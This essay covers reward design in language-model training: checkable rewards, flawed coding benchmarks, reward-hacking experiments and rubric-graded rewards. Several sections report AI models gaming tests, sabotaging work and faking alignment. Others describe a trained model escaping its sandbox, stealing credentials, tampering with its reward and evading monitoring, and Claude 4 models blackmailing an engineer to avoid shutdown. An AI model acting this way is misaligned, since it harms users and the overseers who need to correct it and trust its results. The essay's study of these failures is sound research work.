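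Silver and Sutton go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that human data will increasingly limit progress and that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In their view, when people judge an action before seeing its consequences, the system can't learn better strategies that those people fail to appreciate. They would rather judge actions by measurable results, such as heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant or exam scores for a language tutor.

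Silver and Sutton still give users a role. Someone who rates a cake after eating it is reporting a result, rather than predicting one from the recipe. They also suggest that a neural network could combine many measurements into a reward and that users' satisfaction could adjust the combination, so that a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of practice.

This way, people still decide the goal, which is where their judgement seemed to matter most in the earlier cases. The weaknesses of that judgement also remain. A fitness assistant rewarded for daily steps might recommend long walks to someone with an injured knee. The user could correct this by complaining, but might not notice the harm, or might enjoy the assistant's praise too much to complain.

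*Scalar reward is not enough* disputed the first paper. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticized the second in a 2025 post, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argued that a sufficiently capable system could raise its reward by deceiving or manipulating its users, and that Silver and Sutton hadn't shown how to prevent this. Neither paper by Silver and his colleagues reports an experiment that would settle the matter. R1-Zero's results support their claims on tasks with a reliable check, though it started from a model already trained on human text.

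### How far checkable rewards reach

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards is now standard for improving mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek also used it for multiple-choice science questions, logic puzzles and programs that have to pass tests. These are easy to check too, although tests can be faulty. According to DeepSeek's supplement, a language model can compare an answer with a known reference fairly reliably if the answer is no longer than a phrase or a sentence. People still write most of the questions and reference answers, so they do much of their judging before training begins.

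Proofs are becoming easier to check. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, but most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of such proofs, replacing the annotators that Lightman and colleagues needed. It then trains a model on these labels to judge proofs from their text alone. This saves a lot of expert time, but the final judge is still a learned model, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a policy can exploit a learned judge of steps just as it can exploit other reward models.

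That paper proposes having a program check each step's output against a rule. For example, if a step should return a date, the program can reject anything that isn't a date. Such a check is hard to fool, but it checks little, since a wrong date would still pass. For systems that act over many steps, such as those that browse the web, often no rule can determine whether a particular action was correct, so developers have to estimate its value from the outcome.

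Even automatic checks make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* finds that the effect of these mistakes depends partly on the model being trained. A model can't learn to exploit a checker if it never produces answers that the checker wrongly accepts. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. As in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, a check that has worked for one model may fail with the next.

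Most chatbot requests still have no reference answer to check a response against. Developers have tried to extend automatic rewards to these requests by giving an AI grader written criteria, but the quality of the rewards then depends on who writes the criteria and how well the grader applies them.

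## Coding agents: when passing the tests is not the task

Checking a computer program is harder than checking the single answer to a contest mathematics problem. A computer can run the program and compare its results with the right answers, but the program has to work for every input its users might give it, and tests can try only a sample of those inputs.

Suppose a model has to write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests use 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900. A program that only stores the answers for those three years also passes. But a correct program fails if the tests call it by a name that wasn't in the instructions. The program with three stored answers then scores higher than a working one, which makes the tests a hackable proxy in the formal sense.

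Adding tests at random wouldn't help much. The divide-by-4 rule is wrong for only 3 years in every 400, so the faulty program would pass 20 tests of randomly chosen years with a probability of

(397/400)²⁰ ≈ 0.86

A single test of 1900 would catch it, but whoever writes the tests has to think of century years.

### Right answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands until it finishes a job. Developers have often measured these agents with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a human developer fixed it. Its *patch*, or proposed change, has to pass the tests for the fix, which the agent can't see, without breaking anything that worked before.

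OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these problems had faults serious enough to make correct solutions fail.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, a developer had fixed three bugs at once in a mathematics library, and the tests checked all three fixes although the description mentioned only one.

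These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. If every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty, or 16%. The audit also doesn't show that any model learned from these tests, because SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, not a training set. But researchers build training problems from similar material, and the same faults there would affect the reward.

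A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix, so a high score on such problems is weak evidence of programming ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included an option that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the model correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced it.

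Some patches also pass the tests even though a project's maintainers would reject them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

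Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

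METR's maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR checked whether the tests had rejected a correct solution, and OpenAI checked only whether they could. A patch can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair. METR's sample was also small, and it didn't concentrate on problems that models kept failing.

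Wrong patches often do more than the problem required. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that passed every test the developers had written. Among those that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because they made faulty extra changes to the program's behaviour. A vague description can also lead to a wrong patch, because the agent has to guess what the developers wanted.

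### What a model can learn from weak tests

In training, the two kinds of faulty test can make each other's effects worse. Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly in 1 attempt out of 100 and cheats the tests in 5 others. All six attempts earn the full reward, so five of the six make cheating more likely. If the tests also reject the correct solution, only the cheating attempts are rewarded.

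MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in 2025, using coding problems from its real training. They gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat the tests, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it on problems where these methods worked, and it learned to use them.

The misbehaviour spread beyond coding problems. In other tests, the model sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. Something similar had happened in an earlier experiment, after researchers trained a model to write insecure code. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, that model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines.

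MacDiarmid and colleagues found that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, training on varied human feedback about safe behaviour, and telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed. The last remedy is surprising because it leaves the reward unchanged. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to see itself as an assistant that breaks rules.

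The feedback had to be varied because feedback on ordinary chats improved the model's behaviour in chats but left much of the problem in agent tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Most of their safety training used chats without tools, which had been enough for earlier models that people mostly talked to. But in fictional dilemmas where they could act through tools, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

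### A model trained on tests that its developers knew were weak

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers led by Richard Qi trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew were exploitable. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus. Anthropic did this work after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation in July.

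In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to avoid monitoring and gave dangerous advice when a grader would reward it. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

But the model appeared well behaved when a task had no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no signs that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to help by saying they would grade the answer and making the grader visible.

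This pattern is less alarming than the broad change that MacDiarmid and colleagues found, but it is harder to detect. Ordinary safety tests barely revealed the problem. People rating the model's chats would probably have approved of them, and their ratings would have revealed little about what the model did when a program scored its work.

The researchers deliberately chose exploitable training environments to imitate what might happen if a company made little effort to prevent cheating. The experiment therefore shows how a lot of reward hacking can affect a capable model, but it doesn't measure how much hacking occurs in normal training. It also can't establish whether hacking caused any particular incident, although the researchers consider it a plausible contributor.

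### When cheating doesn't spread

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these effects. In a July 2026 study, a team trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of exploitable coding problems. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, they never described the exploits to the models, which had to discover them through practice. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often on some unfamiliar problems. But training made almost no difference on six tests of wider misbehaviour taken from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

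The team also tried forbidding the cheating in very strong terms while continuing to reward it. The models cheated less for a short time, then went back to it because the reward outweighed the instruction. Even this conflict between instruction and reward didn't produce wider misbehaviour.

The team's best explanation is that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to seek rewards. In new situations, they often tried one exploit and gave up when it failed. The result is limited because nearly all the training problems involved software, and the training may have been too short. Both models did become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate examples of bad behaviour.

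A British government team repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment on open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour appeared in only some training runs, and mostly on a few of the tests.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes the difficulty of getting models to cheat at all. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem had a weak checker and a secure one, so a program that passed only the weak one had probably exploited it. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless instructed to look for exploits. Many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak checker had missed, so the measurement of cheating was ambiguous.

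EleutherAI then trained models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, while Qwen used less than 5%.

These studies agree that weak tests can teach models to cheat, but they disagree on how easily this happens and how far the effects spread. The models, the training and the variety of exploits all differed, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Hacker-Opus may not be typical of training on code, and the failures to reproduce it don't show that weak tests are harmless.

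### Repairing the tests and reviewing samples

The obvious remedy is to write better tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) proposes automating this in two stages. The first finds the parts of a program that a fix affects and adds tests for any that the old tests missed. The second creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them. In the leap-year example, the second stage might produce the divide-by-4 program and add a test for 1900.

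Stricter tests can also reject more correct programs. The method is meant to avoid this by checking whether a program does what it should, without requiring details specific to the original developer's fix. Someone still has to decide which details are essential. For example, a test that requires a particular function name is unfair if the name is arbitrary, but reasonable if other programs already use it.

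OpenAI's experience shows how much human work this can take. SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired benchmark. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems to choose its 500, yet the 2026 audit still found serious faults. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

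For the later audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each problem. The review with AI agents identified 200 broken problems, and the engineers identified 249. The biggest difference was in tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers found to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the review with agents in 4.1%. AI models can reduce the work of an audit, but here they were more likely to miss faults that reward bad code.

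Developers can also have people read a random sample of the attempts that earned high rewards. If an exploit occurs in 1% of those attempts, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it occurs in 0.1%, the chance is about 26%. Once a reviewer recognises an exploit, engineers can correct the test and resume automatic scoring, so people don't have to score millions of attempts themselves.

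This works only if reviewers can recognise the exploit, and the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many faulty programs. Maintainers who know a project well should do better, although those in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. Reviews also have to continue during training, because a rare exploit can quickly become common once training rewards it.

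### Does human feedback have to cover every kind of task?

No company can have people judge every kind of work an agent might do. Experiments that Anthropic ran after Claude 4 suggest that this isn't necessary, even though feedback on chats didn't prepare Claude 4 for using tools.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test dilemmas and in which the assistant always avoided the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. Using the company's reward model to choose examples worked even worse. The researchers think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations, so its scores had the same gap as the original feedback.

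Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then matched the larger set's result with 28 times less data, using ordinary chats without tools in which a user had an ethical problem and the assistant gave careful advice. The model trained on these chats also behaved better in a broader set of safety tests than the models trained on imitations of the dilemmas.

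Small changes to the setting helped too. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to chat-based safety training, the model behaved much better as an agent, even though the tools were no use for the user's request. It seems the earlier training had partly taught the model to associate good behaviour with conversations without tools.

OpenAI has found similar transfer with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model wrote criteria for good answers and realistic conversations that tested each trait in areas such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. The researchers compared the trained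 model with one that had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, while 3 results were significantly worse. In another version, the trait conversations covered only health, and the training included no extra coding examples. This model still cheated less on impossible coding problems, where its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, but it continued to cheat often.

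To test whether the conversations or the rewards mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while trait training improved results on seven. Realistic conversations weren't enough without a reward that distinguished an honest answer from one that merely pleased the user.

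OpenAI ran these experiments on its own models, and many of the evaluations were internal, so independent researchers would need to repeat them. People chose the traits, but a language model wrote the conversations and criteria, so the experiments involved much less direct human feedback than RLHF. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the traits are a starting point for research, and that society has to help decide which values AI systems should have.

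Human feedback therefore doesn't have to cover every kind of task to discourage cheating in general, but it can't supply the details of a particular job in advance. A model that learned honesty from conversations about health might refuse to submit a leap-year program that is only a list of three answers. But if the task description doesn't say how to treat dates before the modern calendar, even an honest model has to ask or guess.

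## Written grading criteria: human standards applied by an AI grader

With a rubric, people write the grading criteria and an AI grader applies them, so people don't have to judge the behaviour being graded. This costs far less than paying labellers, and it has improved models' answers to medical and scientific questions. But the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes and anything the rubric leaves out. The reward doesn't show either problem, so someone still has to check the answers.

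*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. The method used a fixed set of written principles for every task and replaced many of the human labels with an AI model's judgements. In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues used AI-labelled preferences to scale up RLHF, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Many newer systems use a separate rubric for each question.

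### From a checklist to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, researchers at the data company Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones. Few expert-written rubrics were available, so they had OpenAI models write about seven or eight criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

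One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending the lower dose. Explaining why the first dose should be smaller is important, and commenting on one of the blood test results is optional.

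During training, another model, GPT-4o-mini, marked each criterion as met or not met. The reward was

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A verifiable reward is the simplest case of this formula, with a single criterion such as "the final answer is 42".

Suppose a medical rubric has four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the first is a safety warning. An answer that omits the warning but meets the other three criteria scores

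(3 + 1 + 1) / (5 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 0.5

Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, as DeepSeek did. If the group average is 0.4, this training makes the answer without the warning more likely.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* by setting the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. But if every answer in a group omits the warning, the model learns nothing from that group. Partial marks avoid that problem but allow good qualities to make up for a dangerous omission.

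Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, although a single mark doesn't show which criterion an answer failed. Compared with training on marks from a grader that had no criteria, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, not percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gave the marks in training and also graded the HealthBench answers. The smaller gain on the science test is reassuring because that test has an answer key and so doesn't depend on an AI grader's judgment.

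Rubrics can also add to a verifiable reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right, which R1-Zero's reward does not do.

### When the grader is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, distinguished two ways rubric training can fail. The grader may apply the criteria wrongly, or the criteria may be incomplete. To measure the first problem, they trained a small Alibaba model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then graded the same answers against the same criteria.

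Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and worked out what share of this new credit all three stronger models rejected:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in only about 10% of its marks on ordinary medical answers from before training. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training comes to favour. Larger models didn't avoid the problem, as wrong credit rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

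The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Graders accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated, or accepted a point that was only related to the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were almost the same. In the bicarbonate example, one criterion requires the full calculation and then the reduced dose, so a grader that accepts the calculation alone makes the first kind of mistake. Splitting such criteria into separate items might prevent some of these mistakes.

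The grader's mistaken credit also affected results on an outside test. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. This is overoptimisation again, with a grader and a rubric in place of a reward model. With GPT-OSS-120B as grader, the HealthBench score rose and then held steady.

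### When the criteria are incomplete

A better grader didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.9 lower for accuracy. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. An extra paragraph on side effects could therefore earn marks even if one of its claims was false. The answers grew to 2.8 times their original length, and the number of incorrect claims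 rose.

The imbalance probably arises because it is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is only correlational and that they trained each version once. The judges were also models rather than doctors or patients. Even without the rubric, they had instructions to consider five general qualities and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, so they too were applying a written standard, though a broader one. The two standards led to different judgments, and the broader one seems closer to what people need from medical advice.

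About 76% of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that reward including specific content, and the trained model's HealthBench score rose even though the judges preferred the original model's answers. A higher score is therefore evidence that a model covers more of what physicians listed, but not enough to conclude that its answers are better overall.

### How accurate does the grader have to be?

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach a more relaxed conclusion. The researchers trained small Alibaba models on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to 12 AI graders, or verifiers. Three expensive models then graded the results.

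Google's Gemma 4 26B was one of the best choices of grader. It cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a 100-point scale, models trained with Gemma scored an average of 1 point below those trained with the best grader in each test. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results and never used the expensive models, including Claude, as training graders, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemma would train a model as well as Claude would.

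A grader's agreement with the expensive models didn't reliably predict how well it worked in training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them on 84% of HealthBench criteria and Grok 4.20 on 78%, yet the model trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 37 and the one trained with Grok scored 46. One reason may be that some grading errors cancel out in GRPO. Suppose two answers to the same question deserve 0.6 and 0.4. Wrongly adding 0.2 to both does no harm, but adding 0.3 only to the second because it is longer makes training favour the worse answer.

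Very poor graders did cause damage. One grader agreed with the expensive models only about half the time, and when it graded the smallest policy, that policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader still finished with a higher HealthBench score than it started with, so an unreliable grader can be useful. The training runs also differed in length. Plesner and colleagues' medical runs used about 96,000 answers each, while Mahmoud and colleagues used about a million (12,519 medical questions, five passes, 16 answers per question in each pass). With GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked after roughly 400,000 answers, then fell. The models and settings differed, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but a much shorter run could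 easily have ended before the decline.

Plesner and colleagues also scored their trained models with rubrics, so their results can't show whether the rubrics left out something important. They didn't test specifically for reward hacking. On legal and financial questions, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost the 5,000-token limit, whichever grader was used. The researchers say they can't tell whether the extra text was useful detail or padding.

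The papers leave open whether a more accurate grader reliably trains a better model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two graders, while Plesner and colleagues compared more but didn't repeat their runs in a controlled way. A cheap grader seems reasonable for a short run, as long as someone checks the answers as well as the scores.

### Criteria written by experts and by models

Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training:

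| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written criteria, using reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8% |

Model-written criteria worked about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. Without one, the criteria barely improved on asking a grader to compare the response with a reference answer. Models can therefore save experts from writing thousands of checklists, but they still seem to need an expert's knowledge.

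Model-written rubrics may also be worse at predicting mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from these rubrics, the score didn't change. They suspect that writing useful pitfalls takes human intuition and subject experience. Mahmoud and colleagues' study is consistent with this. Less than 9% of the weight in their automatically generated rubrics was for correctness or avoiding faults, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench, which physicians wrote. The physicians still gave most of the weight to things an answer should include, so using experts reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it.

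Experts can also contribute a small number of judgements that a model then applies many times. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite people's questions so that a search system would find better documents (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). Specialists graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the original meaning (0.35), keeping important names and details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). They checked the AI grader's scores against the specialists' grades before training, then combined those scores with an automatic measure of the search results.

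| Training method | Answer found in top 3 results | Answer found in top 10 results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Reward of 1 for a hit, 0 for a miss | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| More detailed automatic reward | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Automatic reward plus specialists' criteria | 74.0% | 83.9% |

Rewriting the question improved the searches only once the criteria were added to the reward. With the hit-or-miss reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups of rewrites, so GRPO learned nothing from the rest. The detailed automatic reward raised this share to 41.4%, but the searches were still no better than with the original questions. Adding the criteria raised the share only slightly further, to about 44%, so they seem to have helped mainly by favouring better rewrites.

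The paper's headline improvement of up to 6% is the full method's gain over training that made the searches worse. Its gain over leaving the question unchanged was about 2 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues intended the method for finance, but they tested it on Natural Questions, a collection of general questions with known answers. They also didn't compare the specialists' criteria with criteria that a model had written alone, so the results show that a good rubric helped, but not how much of the benefit required specialists.

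### Judging a story is easier than writing one

A model can sometimes recognise a better answer than it usually writes. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this with fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. A small Alibaba model wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won the most comparisons. A much stronger model preferred these picks to the small model's ordinary stories. The advantage grew when there were more stories to choose from, and it was larger for a bigger model.

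The researchers then used this ability for training. A frozen copy of the starting model compared each new story with seven others from the same prompt, using one criterion at a time, such as a clear plot. The story's score on each criterion was the fraction of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, the researchers added another criterion, gave it half the total weight, and split the other half equally among the older ones.

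They changed the reward regularly because training on one criterion stopped helping. In a separate test, stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. A story's plot can improve while everything else gets worse, just as medical answers became more complete but less accurate.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than most of the results above, because people judged the finished work. In a separate test with an AI judge, the model trained with the full method beat the original 73.9% of the time. A model trained on pairwise comparisons with all the criteria from the start won 69.6% of the time, and one trained on separate marks from a fixed rubric won 57.5%. For stories, comparing them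 in pairs seems to have mattered more than adding the criteria gradually.

On HealthBench, the gradual approach mattered more. Motwani and colleagues replaced the separate rubric for each question with 13 general criteria. Their full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training on question-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had found that general criteria worked badly, but those were generic points such as being concise, whereas Motwani's 13 came from HealthBench's own rubrics. The method used no human labels during training, but it still relied on physicians' ideas of a good answer.

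A model that can recognise good work may still fail to train itself. When Plesner and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model mark its own medical answers, its score on hard questions fell from 16 to 8, and they couldn't explain why. Motwani and colleagues' success may have depended on comparing answers instead of marking them separately.

### What people still have to do

People are most clearly needed to choose the criteria. Motwani and colleagues had to specify their rubric by hand. A model can draft criteria, but a person has to decide whether a story should be original or merely clear, or whether a medical answer should be thorough or short enough for a worried patient to read.

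Exact weights seem to matter less. Removing the importance labels from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics slightly raised the HealthBench score, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Bansal and colleagues varied the specialists' criteria from 15% to 45% of the total reward and got almost the same results. But average scores can hide a rare, serious failure. People still need to decide which faults an answer can make up for and which, like the missing safety warning, should reduce its reward to zero.

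A quick check of the grader isn't enough. Plesner and colleagues had two specialists review 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's marks. The specialists found no errors, but 50 marks are too few to rule out occasional mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 3,200 expert judgements in each subject and found that their three stronger models agreed with the experts about as well as experts typically agree with one another. But the answers being graded came from older models that hadn't trained against the rubrics, so people also need to check the grader's marks on the current policy's answers.

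Automatic checks can reduce this work. In Yu and colleagues' system, which answers questions about images, a model extracts a value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. Across three sets of training data, the full system scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than a version trained on final answers alone. A program can check a date or a dose this way, but not whether an explanation is clear.

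The criteria also need revising as the model's behaviour changes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which models began adding long evaluations of their own work that fooled the grader. The researchers then added criteria against this. A first draft would probably not have included such a rule, because the behaviour appeared only after training had begun to reward it.
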